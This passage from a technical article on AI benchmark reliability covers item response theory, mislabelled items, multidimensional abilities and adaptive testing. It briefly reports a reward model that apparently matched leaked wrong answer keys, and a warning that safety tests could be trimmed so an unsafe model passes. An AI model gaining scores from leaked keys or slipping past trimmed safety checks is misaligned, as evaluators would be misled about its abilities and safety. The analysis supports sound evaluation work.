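The last two models differ by 1.9 points in accuracy. A model that had learned the wrong answer keys could gain 3 points, which is enough to reverse their order.

Land and Bikel found a model that may have done something like this. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B is a reward model, trained to score other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the labels that the test had identified as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. The benchmark's labels may have leaked into its training data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks, but we can't tell which from its answers.

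Items that no model solves are especially suspect. On 27 of the 20,986 items, every model except the reward models disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel inspected these by hand and judged 22 to be mislabelled and 5 to be matters of taste, which left no hard items with correct labels. All 27 came from preference benchmarks, so the proportion of mislabelled items could be very different on a test of advanced mathematics.

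Faults in a benchmark can also change how models rank. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, had the third-lowest score on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and the second-highest afterwards. A few wrong answer keys could hardly cause such a large change. The grader is a more likely cause, since about 30 of the first 100 questions were invalid and almost all of those had grading problems.

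Benchmark makers who look for hard items can collect faulty ones by accident. Suppose 5% of 1,000 candidate questions have wrong answer keys, and current models fail all of those and 20% of the sound ones. If the makers keep only the questions that models fail, they keep 50 faulty questions and 190 sound ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%. Filtering for difficulty therefore makes it more important to check the answer keys.

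### Items on which the better model does worse

Even when every answer key is correct, the item response theory models used so far make the strong assumption that an AI model with more ability than another has a higher chance of success on every item with a positive slope. The size of this advantage can vary from item to item.

Hu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Are Benchmarks Reliable?*. They gave each item 20 times to each of six models, ranked the models by overall performance, and checked whether any higher-ranked model succeeded on the item less often than a lower-ranked one by more than chance would explain. The repeated attempts matter because a single failure by a strong model could be bad luck. This table gives the percentage of items that failed the check for three sets of six models.

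| Benchmark | Qwen3 models | Qwen2.5 models | Mixed developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 56% | 48% | 58% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 32% | 27% | 31% |
| TriviaQA (quiz questions) | 25% | 26% | 37% |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 20% | 20% | 27% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 9% | 4% | 28% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 8% | 4% | 7% |

The check is designed to fail at most about 5% of items by chance, so MATH comes close to satisfying the assumption. GPQA clearly violates it, but probably not because half its answer keys are wrong. Land and Bikel's test, which looks for a falling curve across models with a much wider range of ability, flagged under 4% of the items in GPQA Diamond, a more carefully checked subset. The Qwen models have at most 32 billion parameters, and many of them may have been mostly guessing. If so, their ranking would be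 partly arbitrary, and a weak model's tendency to choose a particular option could easily put it ahead of stronger models on some items. The failure rate could be much lower for frontier models.

In GSM8K, few items violate the assumption when the models tested come from one family, but more than a quarter do when the models come from several developers. Models from one family probably share more of their training and write answers in more similar ways, so their strengths are more alike. A single scale may therefore suit several sizes of one model much better than a leaderboard of models from different developers.

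Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, looked for patterns in these exceptions. They analysed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 items from BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, using an extension of the Rasch model:

ln( P ÷ (1 − P) ) = θ − b − distance between the AI model and the item

The method places AI models and items on a two-dimensional map. A model is more likely to solve an item near it on the map than you would predict from the model's ability and the item's difficulty alone. So two models with the same ability can be good at different items.

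DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and a version of Phi-3-mini differed by only 14 right answers in total, but on 2,158 items one was right and the other wrong. Phi was right on 1,086 of these and DeepSeek on the other 1,072. This count alone doesn't contradict a single scale of ability, because two equally able models with a 56% chance of answering each item correctly would differ on about half the items by luck.

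The results for particular tasks are much harder to explain by luck. Phi scored 92% and DeepSeek 56% on questions about the order of adjectives, but Phi scored 22% and DeepSeek 56% on questions about geometric shapes. Each task has 250 items, so both gaps are more than eight standard errors. Luo and colleagues chose this pair as an illustration, but their separate analysis of 100 models is more systematic. In all ten tests, adding the map improved predictions of answers that the fit hadn't used.

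Some differences between models have little to do with ability. In a BBH task about who is telling the truth, the model BgGPT solved all 122 items whose answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 whose answer was "No". Another model, Hebrew-Gemma, did the reverse. The two models disagreed on all 250 items, but both scored about 50%, as any model that always gave the same answer would.

Luo and colleagues estimated how much such tendencies affected each model's score. When they removed this effect, Phi fell from 396th to 814th place and DeepSeek rose from 344th to 97th. The corrected ranking isn't necessarily better, though. In a separate experiment with 17 models, they compared rankings based on option letters with a ranking based on the text of the options. Correcting for letter preferences lowered the agreement from 0.98 to 0.88.

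### Benchmarks that measure several abilities

If items fall into groups that favour different models, the benchmark may be measuring several abilities. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* looks for such groups in MMLU-Pro by factor analysis, which searches for a small number of underlying dimensions that explain why success on some items goes together. The researchers kept four factors:

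- multi-step quantitative modelling, as in calculating the voltage a transformer needs
- recall of facts with simple reasoning
- explaining concepts
- applying knowledge to particular cases

These groups cut across academic subjects, so two physics questions could depend on different factors.

The researchers chose how many factors to keep, and GPT-5 proposed descriptions of them, which people then revised. With 72 models and 1,000 items, other groupings might fit about as well. The analysis is therefore stronger evidence that MMLU-Pro measures more than one thing than that it measures these four. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) also suggests that one general trait may not be enough to describe MMLU results. However, Sharma and colleagues found one dominant factor in the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam.

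A factor can be something other than an ability. The same researchers analysed a task from bAbI, an older set of reasoning tests, in which models have to work out which animal another animal is afraid of. The items formed three clusters, largely according to their right answer. For example, all 240 items with the answer "sheep" were in one cluster. Models apparently differed in which animals they tended to name, not just in how well they reasoned.

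Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) looks for separate abilities across whole benchmarks. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, used multidimensional item response theory, which gives each item a slope for each ability. With two abilities, a typical formula is

P = logistic(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − z)

where z sets the overall difficulty. An item with a large a₁ and an a₂ near zero separates models by the first ability and hardly at all by the second.

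Ai2 applied the method to 100 openly available models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. The method used no information about what each benchmark was meant to test, and it produced two main dimensions, which Ai2 identified as general reasoning and safety. Scores on BBQ, a test of social bias that researchers usually count as a safety benchmark, correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and hardly at all with safety. A low BBQ score may therefore mean that a model misunderstood the questions.

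WMDP tests dangerous knowledge in fields such as biology. Ai2 scored it so that a model does well by refusing or by lacking the knowledge, and these scores correlated at −0.89 with general reasoning. If an evaluator mixed WMDP's items into a reasoning benchmark, most would probably have negative discrimination even with correct labels.

Truong and colleagues' analysis helps explain when this happens. Testing several abilities can weaken the correlations between items but not make them negative, as long as every ability helps on every item that uses it and models that are strong in one ability tend to be strong in the others. A negative correlation that isn't due to chance therefore suggests a wrong label, a faulty grader, or an item on which some ability is a disadvantage. A correlation near zero has more possible explanations.

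Two dimensions don't always rank models better than one score. Ai2 reports that BenchMIRT correctly predicted whether a model would solve a particular unseen question 79% of the time, compared with 70% for a method that used only the model's benchmark average. But the average was slightly better at ranking models on randomly chosen unseen questions. All the models dated from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 warns that a different set of benchmarks could reveal different dimensions.

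### Why MMLU's mathematics items separate models weakly

MMLU's mathematics subjects are a good test of these explanations because their items are hard but have very flat curves. Takayama and Shimizu calculated the following values for five of the 57 subjects. The last column gives the share of the variation between items that a single dimension explains.

| Subject | Average slope | Median difficulty | Share explained by one dimension |
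|---|---|---|---|
| High school government and politics | 1.93 | −0.94 | 63% |
| High school psychology | 1.87 | −0.90 | 64% |
| College mathematics | 0.24 | 1.19 | 28% |
| Abstract algebra | 0.17 | 2.11 | 26% |
| High school mathematics | 0.16 | 2.33 | 21% |

The high difficulties and low slopes both arise partly because even fairly strong models score not far above chance. Under Takayama and Shimizu's formula, which includes the factor of 1.7 mentioned earlier, an item with the average slope and median difficulty (2.33) for high school mathematics has an expected score of 29% for a model one standard deviation below average and 41% for one a standard deviation above. Guessing would give 25%. The formula has no floor for guessing, which inflates the difficulty estimates, as with the MMLU difficulties discussed earlier. A difficulty of 2.33 therefore doesn't show that these items would suit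 a model with that ability.

Wrong answer keys are one possible cause. Truong and colleagues checked a sample of five MMLU subjects, including abstract algebra, and found that key errors were more common in questions that needed complex computation. Some questions had lost their correct option when MMLU's makers cut the options from five to four. Takayama and Shimizu didn't allow slopes below zero, so items that stronger models are more likely to get wrong would be among the 3,697 of MMLU's 14,042 items with a slope of exactly zero. However, 45% of the high school mathematics items have zero slopes, while only 88 of 997 GSM8K questions were judged ambiguous or wrongly keyed in an earlier revision, so wrong keys probably don't explain most of the zero slopes.

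The items may also be sound but measure mathematical skill instead of the general knowledge that dominates MMLU. This would explain weak correlations with MMLU's total score, but Takayama and Shimizu fitted each subject separately, so they compared the high school mathematics items only with each other. The items still had little in common. If they measure something other than general knowledge, it must be several different skills, or one skill that the test conditions mostly hid.

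The test conditions probably explain much of this, since most of the models had no room to write out their working. Mathematics items separate models well under other conditions. MATH, which asks for a written answer, had the highest average discriminability of the 11 benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues analysed, and it had few violations in Hu and colleagues' check. But its questions differ from MMLU's, and the studies used different models. A direct test would give the same MMLU questions to the same models with room to write out their working. If the slopes rose sharply, the questions would not be the main problem.

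Low slopes also occur outside mathematics. In professional law, 667 of the 1,534 items had a slope of zero, as did 392 of the 895 items about moral scenarios. The law items with a positive slope had a median difficulty of −0.19, so they were not especially hard. Neither calculation nor difficulty explains the low slopes in all of these subjects.

An item's wording may also affect how well it separates models. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the slopes of the same MMLU questions in different languages, finds an average correlation of only about 0.10, and concludes that slopes reflect how an item is phrased in each language. Imprecise slope estimates would also lower the correlation. Under either explanation, a low slope in one language is not enough to show that the question's content is the problem.

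### What gets lost when evaluators delete weak items

Deleting every item with low discrimination will remove many faulty items, but it may also remove every item that tests a particular ability. Suppose 900 of a benchmark's 1,000 items test knowledge and 100 test spatial reasoning. All the items have a slope of 2, a difficulty of 0 and no guessing, and the two abilities are unrelated. A typical knowledge item correlates with the total score at 0.62, and a typical spatial item at 0.07. A rule that drops items with correlations below 0.2 would delete the spatial items and keep the knowledge items.

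The rule deletes the spatial items because there are fewer of them. If the benchmark had 900 spatial items and 100 knowledge items, it would delete the knowledge items instead. If the two abilities had a correlation of 0.5, the spatial items would correlate with the total at about 0.35, and the rule would keep them. Deletion is therefore riskiest for the abilities least related to the rest of the benchmark, which are also the ones the total score measures least well.

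Evaluators can often distinguish a neglected ability from a set of bad items by checking whether the weak items correlate with each other. In the example, each spatial item correlates at 0.62 with the total on the other spatial items. Unrelated items with wrong keys or vague wording would not correlate this way. The check isn't conclusive, and someone still has to read the items, because a shared grading fault or a preference for one answer, as in bAbI, can also make items correlate.

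*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* similarly points out that some MMLU-Pro items discriminate poorly even though experts had reviewed them. These items could be ambiguous, wrongly keyed, or measuring something that makes up too little of the total score.

Selecting items separately for each ability reduces the danger. Ai2 did this with BenchMIRT and found that 10% of the questions generally gave nearly the same results for models' reasoning or safety as the full set. But Ai2 warns that someone could use the same estimates to remove the most informative safety questions, leaving a test that an unsafe model could pass.

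Adaptive tests choose items by their estimated information, so they tend to avoid mislabelled items even if no one deletes them. If they model only one ability, they can also neglect a small group of sound items that measure another. To keep a benchmark's full range, an evaluator should correct or remove items found to be faulty and separately score the sound items that measure another ability.

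## Adaptive testing: choosing items to match each model

An adaptive test gives each model the items most informative about that model. It therefore gives weak models few items they are almost certain to fail and strong models few items they are almost certain to solve. Many standardised exams for people already work this way. Adaptive testing can remove most of the cost of evaluating AI models, but it depends on calibration much more than an ordinary test does.

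### The algorithm

1. Calibrate the items. Estimate each item's difficulty and slope from the answers of a pool of models, then keep those values fixed.
2. Give the new model a starting ability, usually the average of the pool.
3. Calculate how informative each unused item is at the current estimate, and give the model the most informative one.
4. Grade the answer and re-estimate the model's ability from all its answers so far.
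5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the standard error falls below a chosen level or the item budget runs out.

After one right answer, the most likely ability would be infinite, so step 4 needs a prior (a starting assumption) for the model's ability. With a normal prior that has a mean of 0 and a variance of v, the new estimate is the ability θ at which

Σ a(u − P) = θ ÷ v

where the sum covers the items answered so far, u is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the predicted chance of success.

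Suppose a bank has an item at every tenth of a unit of difficulty, all with a slope of 2, and the prior on ability has a standard deviation of 2. Since the slopes are equal, the most informative item is always the one whose difficulty is closest to the current ability estimate. Here are the first four items for a strong and a weak model.

| Item | Strong model: difficulty | Answer | New estimate | Weak model: difficulty | Answer | New estimate |
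|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | right | 0.98 | 0 | wrong | −0.98 |
| 2 | 1.0 | right | 1.74 | −1.0 | wrong | −1.74 |
| 3 | 1.7 | right | 2.34 | −1.7 | right | −1.26 |
| 4 | 2.3 | wrong | 1.91 | −1.3 | wrong | −1.58 |

The two models share only the first item. The weak model's third answer was right, so its fourth item was harder than its third. The standard errors are now about 0.6, which is small enough to tell these two models apart but far too large to rank two strong ones. If the weak model had taken the strong model's four items, it would have failed all of them about 95% of the time, and the test would have shown only that its ability is low.

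A test needs at least 25 items with a slope of 2 to reach a standard error of 0.2. The benchmark from the earlier section on the spread of difficulty has 100 such items, with difficulties spaced evenly between −3 and 3, and its standard error is about 0.17 for most models. An adaptive test could reach 0.2 with about 32 of those items, plus a few to find the right difficulty range for each model.

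As the test continues, each model gets items it has roughly an even chance of answering correctly, so every model's accuracy approaches 50%. Accuracy therefore can't rank the models, but the ability estimates can, because they take into account how hard each model's items were.

### Fluid Benchmarking

Hofmann and colleagues tested this algorithm on models in training, under the name Fluid Benchmarking. They calibrated a separate two-parameter model for each of six benchmarks (ARC Challenge, GSM8K, HellaSwag, MMLU, TruthfulQA and WinoGrande), using the results of 102 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then followed six other models through pretraining, the main stage of training. Four had about 7 billion parameters, one had 2.8 billion and one had 65 billion. They used 61 to 94 checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each model.

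They used three measures of quality:

- Rank distance is how far a checkpoint's rank on one benchmark is from its rank by accuracy on another benchmark of the same capability. For example, they compared ARC Challenge with MMLU. Lower is better.
- Variation is the total movement of the score from checkpoint to checkpoint, up and down, divided by the net change over the whole run. A steady climb scores about 1, and a jagged one scores more.
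- Steadiness is the rank correlation between the order of the checkpoints and their scores. It is 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher.

To separate the effects of the ability scale and the choice of items, they also estimated abilities from randomly chosen items.

| Items | Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
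| 10 | Variation | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 10 | Steadiness | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Variation | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 100 | Steadiness | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Variation | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |
| 500 | Steadiness | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

With 10 items, adaptive testing roughly halved the rank distance and cut the variation by almost two thirds. Ten adaptive items also gave about as little variation as 500 random ones.

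Hofmann and colleagues conclude that the ability scale mainly improves validity, which they measure by rank distance, while item selection mainly reduces variation. The rank distance results fit this conclusion, with the scale accounting for 5.9 of the 9.9 places gained with 10 items and 6.3 of the 8.2 gained with 100. The variation results also fit it with 100 items, where selection accounts for 11.7 points of the 13.7-point reduction. But with 10 items, the scale appears to reduce variation more than selection does, by 10.8 points against 7.5.

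The way variation is measured may partly explain that exception. Variation compares small movements with the net change over a run, so stretching parts of the scale can change it even if the order of the checkpoints stays the same. Steadiness depends only on that order. With 10 items, the ability scale hardly improved steadiness, while adaptive selection raised it from 0.48 to 0.76. Comparing random and adaptive items on the ability scale also avoids this problem, and in that comparison selection reduced variation at every test length.

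Adaptive selection also avoided faulty items, which tend to have low estimated information. Hofmann and colleagues counted the MMLU items that an earlier review had marked as mislabelled. On average, a session of 100 random items contained 0.75 of them, and an adaptive session contained 0.01.

On HellaSwag, the method kept measuring progress after accuracy had levelled off. During the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on 500 random items did not rise consistently, while its estimated ability on 500 adaptively chosen items kept rising. The benchmark still had items hard enough to measure this model's progress, but averaging them with easier items obscured it.

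The number of items needed also changed during training. Hofmann and colleagues stopped each test in one series when the standard error fell below the average ability gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. This took about 20 items early in training and more than 80 midway through. The rule places a model roughly but doesn't rank neighbours reliably. If two models are one average gap apart and each has a standard error of that size, the better one will score higher only about 76% of the time.

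These experiments are strong evidence that adaptive testing helps developers monitor training, but weaker evidence that it helps rank finished frontier models. Those models are closer together in ability than the first and last checkpoints of a training run, and they are stronger than the 102 models in the calibration pool.

### Fixed short subsets and the objection about variance

A simpler way to save money is to choose a small set of items once and give it to every model. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this in *tinyBenchmarks* with 100 items per benchmark. They fitted an item response model with several abilities, grouped items with similar parameters into 100 clusters, and kept the item nearest the centre of each cluster. A model's score is the share of these items it solves, with each item weighted by the share of the benchmark in its cluster. A refined version of the score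 also uses the item response model to predict the answers to all the other items.

The aim is to estimate the score on the full benchmark, and the estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average. On MMLU, an estimate from 100 random items would typically be off by almost 4 points for a model with 60% accuracy. But an error of 2 points is still large for ranking models. If the errors in two models' scores were independent, the scores would have to differ by about 7 points before the gap was clearly more than noise.

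*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* argues that such subsets are unsuitable for comparing models, under the heading "The false promise of item response theory for LLMs". The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random starting values, so differences between their scores were noise. The table gives the standard deviation of the ten scores, in percentage points. The last column is a rough estimate for 100 randomly chosen items, assuming that the starting values affect each item independently.

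| Benchmark | All items | tinyBenchmarks, basic score | tinyBenchmarks, refined score | Expected for 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.21 | 2.06 | 2.42 | 2.1 |
| ARC Challenge | 0.80 | 1.80 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| GSM8K | 0.41 | 1.16 | 1.49 | 1.5 |

In a separate comparison of 70 models, the short sets reversed the order of up to 12% of pairs, and reversals were more common among the better models.

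The noise rose sharply, but the table suggests this was mostly because the tests were shorter. The study compared 100 chosen items with the whole benchmark, not with 100 random ones, so it can't show that item response theory increased the noise.

Hofmann and colleagues compared tests of the same length. They also included metabench, a set of short benchmarks that Kipnis and colleagues built in 2025 by selecting informative items. Metabench has an average of 143 items per benchmark.

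| Method | Items | Rank distance | Variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 100 | 16.9 | 19.8 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 100 | 9.8 | 30.5 |
| Adaptive test | 100 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| metabench | 143 | 8.7 | 17.9 |
| Adaptive test | 143 | 8.6 | 5.5 |

tinyBenchmarks produced much more variation than random items, so the objection is right about that method. One likely reason is its unequal weights: if an item stands for 5% of the benchmark, one changed answer moves the basic score by 5 points. The case against metabench is less clear, because its variation was slightly lower than that of 100 random items.

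Hofmann and colleagues reply that the problem comes from giving every model the same items, not from item response theory. Their results support this: the adaptive test used the same kind of statistical model and had by far the lowest variation. However, they measured changes from checkpoint to checkpoint, not differences between models with different starting values, so they didn't repeat the original test. The fixed sets also predicted ranks on other benchmarks almost as well as the adaptive test did. The main advantage of adapting is therefore less noise, which matters most when two models are close.

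### When choosing items helps, and when it doesn't

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, applied Fluid Benchmarking to six safety benchmarks, where "ability" means a tendency to respond safely. They repeatedly held out ten models, calibrated on the rest, and checked how well a short test reproduced the ranking of the ten by their full safety scores. The table gives rank correlations at the shortest length they tried where the adaptive test reached 0.90 or, if it never did, at the length where they stopped searching.

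| Benchmark | All items | Items used | Adaptive | Random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| SimpleSafety | 100 | 20 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.82 | 0.97 |

On AIR-Bench, six items were enough for a rough ranking. The advantage of choosing items adaptively shrank quickly as more were added, and at 38 items the correlations were 0.94 with adaptive selection and 0.93 without it. Six items can't replace the full benchmark as a safety check, because AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk and a six-item test leaves out at least 308 of them. A model could rank well overall while failing badly in one of the omitted categories.

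SafetyBench shows that the most informative items can be unrepresentative. Only 19 models were available to calibrate its 11,435 items, so many of the slopes must be inaccurate. The chosen items may also measure only part of what the full score covers. A fixed set chosen for information reached 0.82, but a similar set with items from every quarter of the difficulty range reached 0.91, which supports this.

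The same problem appears in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026), which studies an AI agent that answers questions about data at Meta. Developers test the agent on 519 questions whenever they change it, and a full run takes about three hours. She and Lin calibrated the questions on 287 earlier runs, then measured how well partial tests estimated the full pass rate on 287 later runs. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

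| Questions asked | Random | Fixed set spread over difficulty | Adaptive, one ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.22 | 5.51 | 9.79 |
| 50 | 4.41 | 3.28 | 6.46 |
| 100 | 2.94 | 2.65 | 2.92 |
| 200 | 1.79 | 1.40 | 1.37 |
| 300 | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.79 |

With few questions, the adaptive test was worse than random selection. It mostly uses questions of medium difficulty for the agent and relies on the Rasch model to predict the agent's results on the rest. If an update improves the agent only on certain kinds of question, that prediction can easily be wrong.

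An adaptive test that allowed for several abilities fixed this. Its error was 1.97 points at 100 questions and 1.03 at 200, and it was lower than that of random selection at every test length. Adaptive testing can therefore work for an agent with uneven skills, but only if the statistical model represents those skills.

Meta nevertheless deployed the fixed sets. An adaptive test must wait for each answer before choosing the next question, while Meta's system runs many questions at once. Giving every version of the agent the same questions also lets developers see which answers changed. Without recalibration, the fixed sets gave lower errors than random selection at 11 of 12 test lengths on 299 runs of five other kinds of agent.

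### Graded answers and stopping when the order is clear

Summaries and translations usually get a score between 0 and 1 instead of a right or wrong mark. Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extended adaptive testing to such scores. They assume that scores vary around an expected value μ as follows:

μ = logistic(θ − b)

variance of the score = k × μ(1 − μ)

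information ≈ μ(1 − μ) ÷ k

If k is 1, a graded answer is as noisy and as informative as a right-or-wrong one. In their data, k was typically about 0.1, so under this model one graded answer gave about as much information as ten right-or-wrong answers to items with a slope of 1.

They also changed the stopping rule. A test that aims for the same precision for every model wastes items on models that are obviously far apart. Their method instead calculates the probability that each model is better than its neighbour in the ranking:

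probability that model 1 is better = Φ( (θ₁ − θ₂) ÷ √(SE₁² + SE₂²) )

Here Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability, and SE is the standard error of each ability estimate. The method keeps testing only the pairs whose order is still uncertain, and it favours whichever model is cheaper to run. If the budget runs out before a pair's order is settled, it reports a tie.

Balkır and colleagues ranked groups of four models on five datasets, with a budget equivalent to 20 items per model. Kendall's tau with the full ranking averaged 0.75 for the adaptive method, 0.71 for a fixed set of highly discriminating items and 0.62 for random items. Four models make six pairs, so these values correspond to about 5.3, 5.1 and 4.9 correctly ordered pairs. The adaptive method's average advantage over the fixed set is small, and the fixed set did better on four of the nine combinations of dataset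 and scoring method.

The adaptive test was more useful for showing which parts of the ranking to trust. When it ranked one model above another with high confidence, the order was correct 99% of the time. The tradeoff was that it classified 51% of pairs as ties, although only 26% were ties on the full data.

The adaptive test also ranked unfamiliar models more accurately than the fixed set did. Balkır and colleagues calibrated on models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, then ranked one model each from Mistral, Qwen and Amazon. The fixed set ordered all three correctly on five of the nine combinations, but it put most of the pairs in the wrong order on both scoring methods for TruthfulQA, where the adaptive test's tau was 0.57 and 0.87. These results illustrate the risk of using a fixed set on unfamiliar models, but three models are too few to estimate how often it misranks them.

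Calibration requires running many models on every item first. Balkır and colleagues estimate that adaptive testing makes up for this extra computation only after about 70 later model evaluations on the same dataset. Adaptive testing is therefore best suited to benchmarks that people will use repeatedly.

### How calibration errors change the ranking

When every model takes the same items and the slopes are equal, the ranking depends only on how many items each model solves, so errors in the estimated difficulties can't change it. They can change it in an adaptive test, where models take different items. Suppose a calibration places all the hard items half a unit too high. Strong models mostly receive those items, so their estimated abilities will also be about half a unit too high, while the estimates for weak models, which mostly receive easier items, will hardly change.

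Errors in the slopes matter even more, because an algorithm that selects for high slopes tends to pick items whose slopes are overestimated. In *How Many Items Do You Really Need?*, a Stanford course project, Katupputhur Ramprasath fitted the two-parameter model to six benchmarks with 42 to 91 models each. A few items had slopes above 100 and dominated the test information. The project attributes this to a few highly diagnostic items carrying nearly all the information about the ranking.

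Slopes that high are hard to believe. On an item with a slope of 100, a model's chance of success would rise from 1% to 99% within a tenth of a unit of ability. A small pool of models can easily produce such an estimate by chance. If every model above some ability solves the item and every model below it fails, the fit keeps improving as the slope rises. In an adaptive test, one answer to this item could appear to measure a model's ability to within 0.02 units, and the test might then stop.

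Slopes estimated on weak models may also be wrong for strong ones. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* calculated how well items discriminated among the 14 best of its 70 models and, separately, among the rest. On ARC Challenge and GSM8K, items that discriminated well among the weaker models often did not do so among the best. Some items separated the strong models even though every weaker model failed them, so a calibration on the weaker models couldn't have identified these items.

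Calibration is least reliable at the ends of the ability scale, where there are few models. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reanalysed 12 models' answers to 29,309 of the items that Zhou and colleagues collected. The table gives the share of items with almost no information (less than 0.0001) at five levels of ability. The second column treats the estimated difficulties as exact, while the third averages over the difficulties that are plausible given the data.

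| Ability level | Estimated difficulty taken as exact | Averaged over plausible difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 70.2% | 9.3% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% | 0.0% |
| Median | 44.4% | 0.0% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% | 0.01% |
| Strongest model | 88.0% | 6.5% |

If the difficulty estimates are taken as exact, the second column implies that 88% of the items provide almost no information about the strongest model. The third column shows that, given the data, the difficulties of these items could be closer to the model's ability. That doesn't prove the items are useful, since even 10,000 items with information of 0.0001 each would give a total of only 1. But an algorithm that treats the estimates as exact would ignore these items, so their usefulness would never be tested.

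Averaging over plausible difficulties improved item selection, but random selection still did better. Mandujano Reyes chose 200 items by their information and ranked the 12 models by accuracy on them. Tau with the ranking from all the items was 0.53 when treating the estimates as exact and 0.77 when using the averages. Random sets of 200 items averaged about 0.87. The test used fixed sets, and random items have an advantage when the goal is to reproduce the full benchmark's ranking. Still, the result is a reason not to trust information values from a pool of 12 models.

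### Models stronger than the whole calibration pool

Hofmann and colleagues point out that a new model that is better than every model in the pool quickly reaches the items that none of them solved. Calibration can't rank those items by difficulty, so the algorithm has no reliable way to choose among them, and a success on a slightly harder item counts the same as a success on a far harder one.

Testing the new model only on items that calibration can rank by difficulty would be very inefficient. Suppose the hardest of these items have a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2, and the model's ability is 5. Each would give about 7% of its peak information, so reaching a standard error of 0.2 would take about 350 items, compared with 25 if their difficulty matched the model's ability. Few benchmarks have that many items at the top of their difficulty range.

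Hofmann et al. and Maia Polo et al. both recommend recalibrating regularly with newer models. For a frontier model, this means running all the unsolved items on it and its closest competitors, which gives up much of the saving for the models that cost the most to test. Recalibration also can't help if the new models solve nearly every item, because an adaptive test can only choose from items the benchmark already has.

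## Building one scale for small and frontier models

A benchmark that ranks small and frontier models together needs informative items at every level of ability between them. Evaluators can give every model one long test, or they can give easier tests to the weak models and harder tests to the strong ones, then place the results on a common scale. Either way, they need to find out how difficult each item is for AI models before relying on it.

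### A design procedure

The evaluator should first decide which models to rank and how small a difference in ability to detect. Suppose the models' abilities run from −3 to 3, and the evaluator wants to detect a gap of half a unit four times out of five at the 5% significance level. The gap must then be 2.8 times the standard error of the difference between two models' estimated abilities. Each estimate therefore needs a standard error of about 0.13, which requires information of about 63.

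When items are evenly spread, test information is roughly the slope multiplied by the number of items per unit of difficulty. With a slope of 2, the evaluator needs about 31 items per unit. The difficulties should extend about one unit past the weakest and strongest models, so the test needs about 250 items in total. If only models between 1 and 3 mattered, about 125 items would be enough. With a slope of 1, both totals would at least double.

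The next step is a pilot, in which models from across the whole range attempt the candidate items. Here are some invented results.

| Item | Small models | Mid-sized models | Frontier models | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 96% | 100% | Use it to rank small models |
| 2 | 5% | 50% | 95% | Use it to rank mid-sized models |
| 3 | 0% | 6% | 45% | Use it to rank frontier models |
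| 4 | 30% | 28% | 31% | Check the answer key and the wording |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | Have experts check it, then hold it in reserve |

The evaluator then chooses enough items for each part of the scale. Choosing only items like item 2, which best separate the pool as a whole, would produce ties at both ends of the ranking, as in the earlier ten-model example. The final scores should come from new runs, because the evaluator used the pilot answers to choose the items.

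The published results should give the standard error at each model's ability, not one figure for the whole benchmark. If the error is 0.13 for mid-sized models but 0.25 for the strongest ones, a gap of half a unit clearly separates two mid-sized models. Between two of the strongest models, the same gap is only 1.4 standard errors of the difference, so they should count as tied.

Finally, the evaluator needs a reserve of harder items and a rule for when to add them. For example, the evaluator could add items when the leading model's standard error exceeds 0.18. In the 250-item test, that would happen when a model's ability reached 4, the difficulty of the hardest items. A model at that level would solve about 96% of the test. Setting the rule in advance prevents anyone from timing the change to favour a particular model.

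A benchmark should add new items to the old ones instead of replacing them all at once. Telling small models apart still requires the easy items, and items that appear in both versions make old and new results comparable. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* points out that published response matrices would show which items are no longer informative and what kinds of new items a benchmark needs.

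### Whether reading an item can replace a pilot

A pilot takes time and money, so it would help if a language model could read an item and predict how well it separates test-takers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, tested this with 793 multiple-choice reading items from Cambridge. Each item's discrimination, the correlation between success on the item and the total score, had already been measured in pretests with students. The researchers asked 42 language models to predict these values, with four prompts each.

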